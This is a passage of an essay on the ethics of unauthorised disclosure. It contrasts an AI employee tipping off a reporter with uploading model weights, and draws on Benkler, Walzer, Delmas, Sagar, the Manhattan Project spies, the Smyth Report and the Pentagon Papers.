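# Exposing institutional wrongdoing versus handing over the protected technology

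## Revealing conduct and handing over a capability

Unauthorised disclosure is the release of protected information by someone authorised to see it but not to pass it on. It takes two quite different forms. Some insiders reveal what an institution has done, as Daniel Ellsberg did in 1971 when he gave *The New York Times* the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about the war in Vietnam. Others hand over the technology that the secrecy protects, as scientists at Los Alamos did when they passed the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. An employee of an AI company who objects to its secrecy may be able to do either.

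Suppose a company has trained a model more capable than any on sale. Its researchers use the model every day, but the company has not told the public that it exists. One employee thinks the public has a right to know. She could tell a reporter that the company is withholding such a model and what its own safety tests found. Or she could copy the model's weights to a public server for anyone to download. Her motive and access would be the same in both cases, but only the upload would give strangers the model itself.

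Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds these with its weights in many layers, and produces a probability for each word or word-fragment that might come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve these probabilities. What the model has learned is therefore stored in a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with those files, a program to run them and enough computing power can use the model without the company's knowledge. They can also train it further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The company's account checks, request filters and usage logs run on its own servers, so they don't cover a copy run elsewhere.

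The phone call is a *conduct disclosure*, which tells outsiders what an institution has done, decided, hidden or built without enabling them to do it themselves. The upload is a *capability disclosure*, which gives recipients the means to do what the protected technology does. Releasing a weapon design or working attack code is also a capability disclosure. A *mixed disclosure* exposes conduct but includes some technical content that a recipient could use. The employee would make one if she sent the reporter the whole internal safety report, including an appendix on how the company trained the model. In each case she is a *principled insider*, a person with authorised access who discloses because she judges the secrecy wrong, not for money, revenge or a rival's benefit. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) defines a whistleblower as someone who comes across wrongdoing at work and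 reports it to end a harmful policy, whether inside the organisation, to a supervisory authority or to the public through the media. She does not meet that definition when she uploads the weights, because she isn't reporting anything.

### Four tests for classifying a disclosure

*What can a hostile reader do afterwards that they could not do before?* The test assumes a hostile reader because a public disclosure reaches everyone, including criminals and foreign intelligence services. From the phone call, such a reader learns who is worth stealing from and that a certain level of performance is attainable, but they still cannot run the model. After the upload, they can run it once they have rented enough computers. The answer also depends on which models are already public. If another developer has published an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) of the same ability,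 the employee's upload adds little, so an upload that would be grave this year might hardly matter in three years.

One test is whether the public needs the content to judge the institution. The phone call passes, because nobody can object to the withholding of a model they have never heard of. The weights are much less useful for this, since they contain no record of who saw a bad test result or what the managers decided next. They do have some value as evidence, because outside researchers could run the model and compare its behaviour with the company's claims. But a few researchers with supervised access could do this and publish their findings, and the public would learn the same thing without receiving the weights.

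A discloser can sometimes take out the technical part without losing the evidence. On the telephone, the employee can leave out how the company trained the model. With the safety report, she can cut the appendix on training and keep the findings, dates and names, which turns a mixed disclosure into a conduct disclosure. The upload contains only the model's weights, so removing them would leave nothing to disclose.

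Neither act can be fully undone, since readers will not forget a news story, but the phone call leaves more decisions open. The company may still release the model, keep it back or delete it, a regulator may step in, and the reporter can correct a mistake. After the upload, the company can ask the server's owner to take down the original, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines, even if the employee turns out to have misjudged the danger.

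The tests distinguish kinds of disclosure, but they don't show whether a disclosure is harmful. The political theorist Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Leaks* (2018), gives the date of the D-Day landings as an example of a secret that the American government was right to keep. Revealing it would have given Germany a fact about Allied plans rather than a weapon, but the result could have been a massacre. The law professor Yochai Benkler, in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (2014), discusses a real leak from the same war. In 1942 Morton Seligman of the US Navy gave a reporter decoded messages about the Japanese order of battle. Japan could not have used the story to build anything, but it could have worked out that the Americans were reading its naval codes, and changed them. A disclosure about conduct can therefore destroy a capability without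 transferring one, and it still needs a justification.

### Conditions for a justified disclosure

Benkler, Walzer, Candice Delmas and Rahul Sagar each set conditions that bear on the employee's choice, though all four had governments in mind. Benkler proposes a new criminal-law defence for leakers and the journalists who publish their material. It remains a proposal, and *The Public Interest Defense*, an article in a Northwestern University law journal, describes genuine reform as unlikely to succeed. Walzer asks how citizens should judge a whistleblower. Delmas, a philosopher, asks in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015) when leaking classified information is morally permissible in a basically democratic state. Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) starts from the weakness of the official checks on secrecy. He finds that neither Congress nor the courts can reliably expose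 abuses, so leaks are a necessary but unpleasant remedy. Steven Aftergood's 2014 review of the book quotes Sagar's five conditions.

| Author | What the author asks of a disclosure |
|---|---|
| Delmas | The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or policies that citizens ought to know about and debate. The insider tries lawful routes first, unless they would be useless. The insider takes serious precautions against harm, by editing the material and choosing recipients with care. |
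| Sagar, quoted by Aftergood | The disclosure reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear and convincing evidence, poses no disproportionate threat to public safety, stays as limited in scope and scale as possible, and happens publicly. Gross wrongdoing excuses anonymity. |
| Benkler | The insider reasonably believes that the material exposes substantial illegality or a systemic failure, takes reasonable steps to reduce the harm, and uses a channel likely to reach the public. |
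| Walzer | The insider first tries to persuade superiors, then acts openly and in person, and answers for the choice of recipient. |

The phone call has a fair chance of meeting the requirements about subject matter. Delmas does not require the hidden thing to be a wrong. One of her examples is the count of civilian and military deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, which the army analyst Chelsea Manning revealed in the files she leaked in 2010. Delmas writes that there was nothing wrong with keeping a count, but that the White House had denied having one. By that reasoning, the phone call could qualify even if the company is right to hold its model back, because the problem is the public's ignorance.

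Benkler comes close to the same position on Perry Fellwock, who told *Ramparts* magazine that the US National Security Agency existed and recorded calls into and out of the country. Most of what Fellwock revealed was not clear wrongdoing. Benkler would still grant him the defence, partly because nobody can oversee an agency without knowing that it exists, but he is less confident than in other cases. Sagar's rule is narrower because it requires an abuse of public authority. A private company has no public authority, so the rule covers an AI company's employee only by analogy.

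Uploading the weights does not count as exposing wrongdoing under either the broad or the narrow definition, because weights are a product of the company's work and do not show anyone's decisions. If the employee also posts internal memos, the memos expose the wrongdoing, and releasing the weights still needs its own defence.

Delmas's theory explains why the addition matters. Following the legal scholar Youngjae Lee, she holds that traitors and spies undermine the core resources a state needs to protect itself, such as its armed forces and intelligence agencies. Government whistleblowers, by contrast, cross the boundary around state secrets to challenge how officials allocate or use power. She calls this "political vigilantism". In a democracy she considers it presumptively wrong, because citizens have decided together who holds which powers, but she thinks good enough reasons can outweigh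 the wrong. The phone call fits her description of whistleblowing. The upload does not exactly fit Lee's description of spying, since the employee may wish her country well. But she gives away the resource itself, and her intentions do not change what the recipients can do with it.

Delmas treats corporate whistleblowing as a separate kind from government whistleblowing. No electorate approved an AI company's confidentiality rules, so the phone call is easier to defend than a leak of classified papers. But the lack of public approval does little to justify the upload, because the people a misused model would hurt are mostly outside the company and had no say in its secrecy or in the employee's decision to end it.

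The uploader can easily meet some of the conditions. She can complain to her managers first and post the weights under her own name, which would satisfy Walzer on both points and meet Sagar's demand for publicity. How long she must keep complaining internally is open to dispute. Delmas excuses insiders who have reason to think that lawful routes are useless, and cites Thomas Drake, an NSA official who complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and Congress, and was later charged under the Espionage Act. Aftergood is more hopeful about official review. He notes that between 1996 and 2012 an American appeals panel overturned classification decisions completely in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly in another 41%. An AI company may have no comparable review process.

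The uploader can provide better evidence than a reporter's unnamed source, because anyone can run the model and see what it does. But this evidence shows only what the model can do, and Sagar wants proof of an abuse.

The employee runs into difficulty over harm and scope. Benkler says a leaker can reduce damage by leaking only material about the wrongdoing, redacting the documents, waiting until the information is no longer dangerous, or giving it to an organisation that has handled sensitive files responsibly. Model weights contain no material about wrongdoing, and a redacted model would either still work or be useless as evidence. Waiting could help if open-weight models caught up, but the upload would then achieve little. Posting the weights publicly meets Benkler's demand for a public channel, but he says unedited online dumps offer no meaningful mitigation. Giving the weights to one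 trusted laboratory would reduce the risk, but Benkler's defence excludes leaks to a private party that are not designed to lead to public disclosure. The employee therefore has no obvious way to both limit the harm and meet the requirement for public disclosure.

A lawyer for the uploader might rely on Benkler's rule for the burden of proof. Once a leaker shows that she exposed something reasonably seen as a violation and tried to limit the damage, the government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the harm is specific, imminent and substantial and outweighs the benefit. Benkler gives general harm little weight because officials have often exaggerated it. The rule works well for documents but badly for leaked weights, whose misuse would look general at trial because nobody could name the victims or the date. However, uploading the weights does not by itself expose a violation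 or limit the damage, so it would not shift the burden to the government.

The conditions do not settle every case of conduct disclosure either. Aftergood thinks that Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked the NSA's surveillance files in 2013, met most if not all of Sagar's five conditions. Sagar disagrees about the outcome. In *Politics*, a Princeton Alumni Weekly profile of him, he expresses sympathy for Snowden and Manning but says that they did the country great harm. The press critic Jack Shafer, in *Live and Let Leak* (2014), objects that Sagar overestimates the damage from leaks and ends up too restrictive. Walzer's essay also drew critical replies in *Foreign Affairs*. The political scientist Peter Feaver thought him too ready to defend whistleblowers, while Allison Stanger made a contrasting criticism, as the Institute for Advanced Study's *The Secret Sharers* (2018) records.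 These disagreements are about how much latitude to give people who leak documents. More latitude would help the employee who phones the reporter but would do little for the uploader.

Walzer cares most about who receives the secrets. He argues that a whistleblower must do her best to ensure that her disclosure serves only its intended purpose, so she must not give secrets to people whose later behaviour she cannot reasonably predict. He faults Manning for choosing WikiLeaks, which he considers partisan. Benkler testified at Manning's trial that a reasonable leaker in early 2010 could have trusted WikiLeaks to limit the damage. Both men assume that an organisation receives the leaked material and decides what to publish. When an employee uploads the technology publicly, no organisation makes that decision, and she cannot predict what thousands of strangers will do with it.

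Walzer also believes that only fellow citizens can vindicate a whistleblower, and only after the event, by agreeing that they should have known about the operation and would have rejected it. This test suits the phone call, because the public can then debate the news and may well conclude that the company was right to withhold the model. Walzer allows for this when he writes that a whistleblower may be right to open a debate and wrong about how it should end. After an upload, the public can still debate the question, but it can no longer decide to withhold the model.

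Someone who favours the upload could reply that the wrong is the company's exclusive control of a powerful technology, and that telling people about it would not end it, as releasing the weights would. Walzer himself says that anyone able to stop an illegal and immoral government operation should do so. But exclusivity alone does not make control of a model illegal or monstrous, and the public would have to debate whether it is unjust. The other accounts rest on a similar division of labour, in which the insider supplies knowledge and other people choose the remedy. An employee would need much stronger reasons to justify choosing the remedy herself, and the strength of those reasons needs separate treatment.

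### Dangerous ideas and dangerous data

The phone call does give outsiders a little help in building the technology, although we have so far treated it as giving none. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) studies how true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. He uses the term *data hazard* for specific data that create a risk when they spread, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. He calls a general idea that can be dangerous even without a detailed specification an *idea hazard*. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all that a suitably prepared developer needs.

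Model weights are an unusually complete data hazard. A government with a bomb blueprint must still find the fissile material and build the weapon, whereas someone with a model's weights needs only computers to run it. News that a company has a remarkable model is closer to an idea hazard. Bostrom points out that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it.

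The reason is partly expected value. A rival company will pay for a risky research project when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *p* is its estimate of the chance of success, *V* the value of succeeding and *C* the cost. Suppose the project costs $1 billion, would be worth $5 billion and seems to have one chance in ten. The expected return is $500 million, so the rival stays out. Then a newspaper reports that another company has done it. If the rival's estimate rises to one in two, the expected return becomes $2.5 billion and the project goes ahead. The rival has learned only that a method exists, but that also gives its engineers a reason to keep going after a failed attempt when they might otherwise have given up.

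Bostrom describes an *attention hazard*, in which someone draws notice to a potent idea that is already public. He warns that clumsy suppression can do the same, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the idea is valuable. Companies also announce their own results. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI published the idea but kept the data. After doing this, a company can hardly argue that an employee hands over the technology by telling a reporter the same sort of fact about another model.

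The employer may instead complain that the employee has cost it a commercial lead. Bostrom distinguishes an *enemy hazard*, information that strengthens someone who may attack us, from a *competitiveness hazard*, information that helps a competitor who means no harm. Only the enemy hazard directly affects public safety, although the two can overlap if a rival races ahead carelessly.

The employee could tell the reporter only that the model exists, or she could add how much computing power went into it, which training method worked and which ones failed, then the code, and finally the weights. Each addition leaves a competent recipient with less work to do to reproduce the model, and there is no natural break in the sequence. The difference between disclosing conduct and disclosing a capability is therefore one of degree, and most of the difficult cases involve both.

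How much capability a disclosure hands over depends on who receives it. A criminal gang with no research staff gains almost nothing from learning that a training method works, while a well-funded laboratory might save a year. If the model itself is uploaded, the gang may gain more than the laboratory, because the gang could never have trained one and the laboratory may already have a model nearly as good.

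## Los Alamos scientists who gave the bomb design to the Soviet Union

During the Second World War, the United States built the first atomic bombs in the secret Manhattan Project, with British and Canadian help. The project's scientists designed the weapons at Los Alamos, a laboratory in New Mexico. Historians now know of four people there who spied for the Soviet Union. The CIA's *Project SOLO and Seborers* discusses the FBI files that revealed the fourth. Two of the four, Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs, were physicists who understood the science they were giving away. Both acted from political conviction, and neither knew the other was spying.

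### What Hall and Fuchs passed on

Theodore Hall arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, aged 18. That October he took leave to spend his birthday in New York, where he and his former Harvard roommate, Saville Sax, looked for a Soviet contact. They found Sergei Kurnakov, a journalist who also worked for Soviet intelligence. According to a Soviet telegram of 12 November, which American codebreakers later deciphered, Hall gave Kurnakov a report on the laboratory and named its leading scientists. Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* quotes the telegram and Kurnakov's own account of the meeting.

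Late in 1944 Sax met Hall in New Mexico and took away a sheet of paper on which Hall had described the principle of implosion. Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, reporters who reconstructed the case in *Bombshell* (1997), concluded that Hall told the Soviets about implosion before Fuchs did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. Shortly after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, the courier Lona Cohen collected more papers from Hall in Albuquerque and carried them past a security check in a box of tissues.

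Fuchs was older and more experienced, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and soon offered to spy for the Soviets. In Britain he passed papers to Ursula Beurton, a German working for Soviet intelligence, and in the United States to Harry Gold, an American courier. He worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 and gave Gold a very detailed account of the implosion bomb in the autumn of 1945. He returned to Britain and kept spying until early 1949. He confessed in January 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

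Implosion was valuable because it made plutonium usable in a bomb. A country can make a bomb from enriched uranium or from plutonium. Enriching uranium means separating two almost identical forms of the metal, which took the Americans vast factories. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and chemists can extract it far more easily. But in a bomb as simple as the one dropped on Hiroshima, plutonium would start reacting too early and the weapon would fizzle. Implosion uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium inward fast enough to avoid this. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) thinks that Los Alamos would probably not have solved the problem in time without three particular experts. Soviet scientists could learn from Hall that the Americans had chosen implosion, and from Fuchs how they had made it work.

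### Their reasons

In a statement that Albright and Kunstel published in 1997, Hall wrote that in 1944 he had been "worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. His wife, Joan Hall, later explained that he had seen economic collapse help fascists to power in Europe and feared that the same could happen in the United States. He worried that a reactionary American government with the only atomic bombs could then dictate to everyone else.

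The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) is suspicious of this account in *Why spy?*. He argues that talk of a balance of power came more easily in 1997 than in 1944, and that Hall, then 19, may have acted as much from ego as from principle. Kurnakov's report of November 1944 partly counters this, because it records Hall's worry that the Soviet Union might arrive at a peace conference "in the position of a blackmailed power". But it also records Hall saying that no other country could be trusted with such a terrible thing, which fits badly with his later claim that he had no interest in helping the Soviet Union. Kurnakov, however, had a reason to make his new source sound loyal. In 1944 Hall probably both feared a monopoly and admired the Soviet Union.

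In his confession, Fuchs said that he had complete confidence in Soviet policy at the time and believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Russia and Germany fight each other to the death. He described dividing his mind into two compartments, one for friendship and one for spying, and called the result a "controlled schizophrenia". Because he meant to benefit a foreign power whose cause he shared, he is at best a doubtful example of a principled insider, and Hall is a better but still imperfect one.

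Both men said they had first intended to disclose much less. Hall had planned a single short meeting, "just to inform them of the existence of the A-bomb project". Fuchs had thought he would tell the Soviets only that work on a bomb was under way. "They wished to have more details and I agreed to supply them," he says in the extract The National Archives published as *Klaus Fuchs confesses*. He called his disclosure of the plutonium bomb's design principle "the worst I have done".

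By their own accounts, Hall and Fuchs both set out to disclose institutional conduct, though to a foreign government instead of the public, and ended up handing over a weapon design. Hall's account may flatter him, since Kurnakov reported that Hall himself proposed further meetings, arguing that everyone knew the principle of the bomb and that what mattered was how far the practical experiments had got. Fuchs's account is easier to believe because it does him little credit. The choice of recipient helps explain both cases, because a newspaper reporter who hears of a secret weapon can publish the story, whereas an intelligence service whose own country is trying to build the weapon will ask for the drawings. Fuchs later grew uneasy and became selective about what he passed on, but he could not say exactly when or how.

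### Whether news of the project would have been enough

If Hall had kept to his original plan and told the Soviets only that the project existed, he would have told them little they didn't already know. In the autumn of 1941, a spy in London had sent Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. By early 1942, Ord notes, several sources had reported that the Americans, British and Germans were all working on one. Soviet scientists had also noticed that the names of prominent American physicists were disappearing from the journals. Hall even told Kurnakov that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb of its own.

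Soviet leaders were slow to act on what they knew about the project. David Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), explains why in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). When the British report arrived, the German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that might be ready in three years was of little help. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected that the report was a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942. In May 1945 Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, were still asking for only 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima had shown the world that the bomb worked.

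Hall could still have served part of his purpose by disclosing the bomb project without the design. If he wanted to keep Soviet diplomats from being taken by surprise at a peace conference, they needed to know about the bomb and roughly when it would be ready, but not how to make one. If he wanted to stop an American government from misusing the weapon, he needed to reach American voters. In 1944 that would have been dangerous, because a newspaper story would also have reached Germany, whose scientists had not worked out how little material a bomb needed and had let their own programme stay small.

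That danger disappeared in 1945. Germany surrendered in May, and President Truman announced the bomb to the world in August. Hall could then have argued in public for international control without giving anyone a design. Instead, he gave Cohen more papers in Albuquerque. The bomb's existence was already public by then, so the later handovers need a different defence.

Hall argued in his defence, correctly, that only a second nuclear power could end a monopoly. Publicity might persuade Americans to restrain their government, but it could not protect anyone if they elected a government that refused restraint. Wanting to break a monopoly is the most direct reason an insider could give for handing over the technology. It therefore matters whether the Soviet Union needed his help, and whether ending the monopoly made anyone safer.

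### How much time espionage saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Vince Houghton, a historian of American atomic intelligence, writes that officials and scientists in the United States had expected it in 1953 at the earliest. Spying accounts for only part of that difference of almost four years, because many Americans also had a low opinion of Soviet science. Holloway shows that they were wrong. Two Soviet physicists had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, close to the British figure.

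The usual estimate is that espionage saved the Soviet project one to two years. Ord traces the upper figure to the historian Richard Rhodes, who bases it mainly on one discovery. In March 1943, Soviet scientists learned from spies that a reactor would produce plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb. Rhodes thinks that without the spies they would have learned this in August 1945, when the Americans made it public. The Soviet project was tiny for most of those 29 months, so it could not have used the whole head start. This information reached Moscow before Hall had started work at Los Alamos.

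Holloway gives a looser range, believing that espionage cut "months or even years" from the programme, as the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported. His evidence includes assessments that Kurchatov wrote for Soviet officials at the time. Kurchatov told one official that the stolen material had given his scientists very important guidelines for their research. He was well placed to judge, since he could compare each document with what his scientists already knew. Holloway still thinks that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the stolen material, only more slowly. They tested a bomb of their own design in 1951.

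Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much the espionage saved the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists did not fully trust what the spies sent and repeated all the work themselves, so they gained less than they would have by simply copying it. He adds that most of the labour in making a nuclear weapon goes into producing the uranium or plutonium. Ord's breakdown of American costs supports this, with 80% going to the two main production sites, Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only 4% to Los Alamos. But a handful of scientists can be cheap to employ and impossible to replace, so Ord warns against judging the hardest intellectual problems by their cost.

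The uranium shortage helps put the spies' contribution in proportion. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough of the metal. That year a Soviet team had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The find may therefore have saved about as much time as some historians credit to all the spies. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

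Some useful secrets were simple. Soviet physicists had calculated that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which put one out of reach. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors that did not need it. The Soviet physicists went back to the problem and solved it almost at once. They had needed to learn only that their conclusion was wrong, an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

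Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), a review of newly opened Russian material, reports that this intelligence first interested the Soviets in such a weapon, but the design did not work. They spent years on it, until early 1954, while a separate team's design produced their first hydrogen bomb.

None of these estimates isolates Hall's contribution. The Soviets would have had a description of implosion from either man alone, though the one Fuchs delivered in 1945 was fuller. Having both was more useful, because Soviet officials worried constantly about disinformation and could check one source against the other. Hall may have brought the Soviet test forward by very little, but he could not have known that when he acted.

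### Whether ending the monopoly made war less likely

Hall told Albright and Kunstel that, had history gone differently, the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. If he had helped to prevent that, he said, he accepted the charge. The journalist David Lindorff has defended Hall, and the introduction to ScheerPost's interview with Lindorff, *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), suggests that Hall may have done as much for the world's stability as Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. The reasoning is that a country with the only atomic bombs can use them, or threaten to, without fearing nuclear retaliation, but an attack becomes far more dangerous for the attacker once a rival has them too.

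Critics can point out that the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union or China with them. They can also argue that the Soviet bomb made the Korean War more likely. Soviet records described by the Russian scholar Evgeny Bajanov in the 1990s cover Stalin's talks with the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung in the spring of 1950. Stalin was about to approve the invasion of South Korea, and he counted the Soviet bomb among the reasons the Americans might stay out. The arms race also sped up. Holloway writes that in January 1950 the American supporters of a hydrogen bomb won the argument by warning that the Soviets, having tested an atomic bomb so early, might be ahead.

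If espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, the American monopoly would otherwise have ended in 1950 or 1951. To show that the spies prevented a nuclear attack, Hall's defenders must identify one that the United States would have launched during that extra time and that a few Soviet bombs deterred. Korea is the obvious candidate, because American leaders considered using atomic weapons after China entered the war in late 1950. But their allies were strongly opposed, and the Soviet Union still had few bombs and no good way of delivering them to American cities. Critics cannot easily show that the spies emboldened Stalin either, since he had other grounds for confidence, including the communist victory in China. Joan Hall's belief that her husband and Fuchs helped to stave off a violent crisis for several decades gives them too much credit, because the long nuclear stalemate would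 have arrived without them.

The evidence does not show that Hall prevented a war or caused one, which makes it a weak basis for an irreversible act. Hall conceded in 1997 that he could easily have been wrong, and that he had been mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state. That mistake was serious because he had chosen to give that state the bomb. He still thought that his younger self "had the right end of the stick".

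### Colleagues who kept the design secret

Others on the project shared Hall's worries. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to bring the Soviet Union in as a partner before anyone used the bomb, to avoid an arms race. He took the idea to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944. Ord writes that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt, who sent him to Churchill, and that Churchill rejected the idea outright. Hall later named Bohr as someone who had seen the same danger, but Bohr had asked elected leaders to make the decision.

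Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the project without revealing its secrets. He had joined because he feared a German bomb. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, say at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year Rotblat had learned that Germany had abandoned its own attempt, and he went back to Britain. Leaving kept his conscience clear, but he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his resignation could not influence anyone. He spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

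In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the German-born physicist James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. It urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan, and warned that a surprise attack would make international control harder to achieve. A scientific panel that included Oppenheimer considered a demonstration and reluctantly concluded that none would persuade Japan to surrender. The Franck Report also argued that secrecy could not prevent an arms race, because Soviet scientists knew enough to retrace the American work within a few years. The date of the Soviet test suggests that this was right, in which case the Soviet Union did not need a stolen design to end the American monopoly.

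Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who did the most to start the American programme, signed the Franck Report and then organised a petition to Truman. He and 69 colleagues signed the version dated 17 July 1945. They asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the full surrender terms and still refused them, and to weigh the risk of an arms race. The petition never reached Truman. According to Ord, it mainly encouraged Groves to move against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories.

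Szilard had no general objection to secrecy. In 1940 he was the leading advocate of keeping technical results out of the journals, and he persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it, and never discovered their mistake. Szilard rightly saw no contradiction between fighting the government's policy and protecting results that might have helped a rival build a bomb.

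Hall approached Kurnakov eight months before the Franck Report, without first trying any lawful route himself. His defenders can reply that a 19-year-old had little hope of changing the policy when Bohr, Franck and Szilard, all eminent men, could not. The scientists' failure might have justified telling the public after the war that they had warned against using the bomb and that officials had kept the warnings from the president, but it would not have justified giving Stalin the design.

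### The Smyth Report

The American government soon had to decide what the public should know about the bomb. Groves expected his scientists to scatter after the war and talk, so he commissioned an official account from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report showed scientists which subjects they could discuss and which might still lead to prosecution. Smyth also wanted to inform the public, writing in the preface that citizens were responsible for their country's policy and could exercise that responsibility wisely only if they had the information.

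Smyth worked with Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, under written rules that set two requirements for every fact. First, it had to be important to a reasonable understanding of the project, or of real scientific interest and use to American researchers. Second, it had to satisfy at least one of these conditions:

- competent scientists generally knew it already;
- they could deduce or guess it from existing knowledge and the news that the project had succeeded;
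- it had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs;
- a small group in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

The first requirement covers what readers need to understand and judge the project, and the second limits what a hostile reader could gain. The condition about the project's success is shrewd because Hiroshima had already shown every government that a bomb was possible, so Smyth and Tolman counted only the help that their report would add to that knowledge. Under these rules, the report described uranium separation, reactors and plutonium production in broad terms. It left out implosion, which Hall and Fuchs had given away.

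Even so, rivals could learn from the report which methods the Americans had tried and which had worked, and so avoid expensive dead ends. Ord thinks it would have greatly helped many other programmes. The Soviet Union gained less because its spies had already supplied much of the contents, but its scientists could use the report to confirm what the spies had told them.

The weight of the criticism depends on what secrecy was for. After the war, many scientists argued that the only real secret had been that a bomb could work. Wellerstein observes that this makes sense if the aim was a permanent monopoly, which no one could have kept. Groves wanted to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build. By his standard, a year's delay was worth having, and both the report and the designs that Hall and Fuchs passed on did real harm. But the report also told Americans what their government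 had built in their name, while the two spies had told the American public nothing.

The first printing also mistakenly included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem that can stop a reactor from running. The editors had meant to keep this secret and removed the sentence from the next printing. Within months, Soviet readers had compared the two versions line by line, found the missing sentence and learned from its removal that the problem was important.

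## The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb article in court

The officials who edited the Smyth Report decided for themselves what Americans could read about the bomb. In 1971 and 1979, publishers rejected the government's judgement about a secret, and the government asked judges for a prior restraint, a court order that forbids a publication before it appears. American judges rarely grant one. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships, but treated this as an extreme exception. The government lost the 1971 case, which concerned a history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it won an injunction against a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which lasted about six months.

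### What Ellsberg copied and what he held back

Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered the history of American policy in Vietnam in 1967. Thirty-six people worked on it for more than a year and filled 47 volumes, with about 3,000 pages of analysis and 4,000 pages of original documents, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion*. They made only 15 copies, which they marked "Top Secret" and "Sensitive". "Sensitive" was not an official classification. They added it to signal that disclosure could cause embarrassment, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* explains.

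The study was embarrassing because it showed that what officials told the public differed from what they believed. Daniel Ellsberg had worked on it as an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Pentagon. In a passage of his memoir quoted by the history website Bunk, he describes the same pattern under four presidents: secret plans to escalate, pessimistic private estimates and public reassurance. During the 1964 election campaign, for example, Lyndon Johnson promised "no wider war" while his officials were already comparing ways to bomb North Vietnam.

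William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, once asked Ellsberg for a single revelation that would attract wide attention. Ellsberg replied that no one page was very important and that a reader might need a thousand pages for the full effect. He recalls the exchange in *Daniel Ellsberg’s Efforts to Release the Pentagon Papers to Congress*, a chapter of his memoir *Secrets*. His answer fits poorly with Sagar's condition of limited scope. But Ellsberg was alleging a habit of deception that had lasted for about twenty years, and he needed the bulk of the study to prove it because officials could have dismissed a handful of memos as exceptions.

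Ellsberg took the first pages from his safe at RAND on 1 October 1969, he says in a documentary excerpted by Democracy Now!, and spent much of the next year and a half looking for a member of Congress to release the study. The Constitution protects members from being questioned elsewhere about what they say on the floor, and a speech there could lead to public hearings. Fulbright took nearly everything Ellsberg had but would not publish it. He asked the defense secretary for an official copy several times without success, and his aide worried that a leak would cost the whole Senate its access to classified papers. Senator George McGovern promised to read the study into the record, then backed out a week later because he was running for president. Senator Charles Mathias, a Republican, preferred papers about President Richard Nixon. Congressman Pete McCloskey was willing to act but wanted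 to try official requests first.

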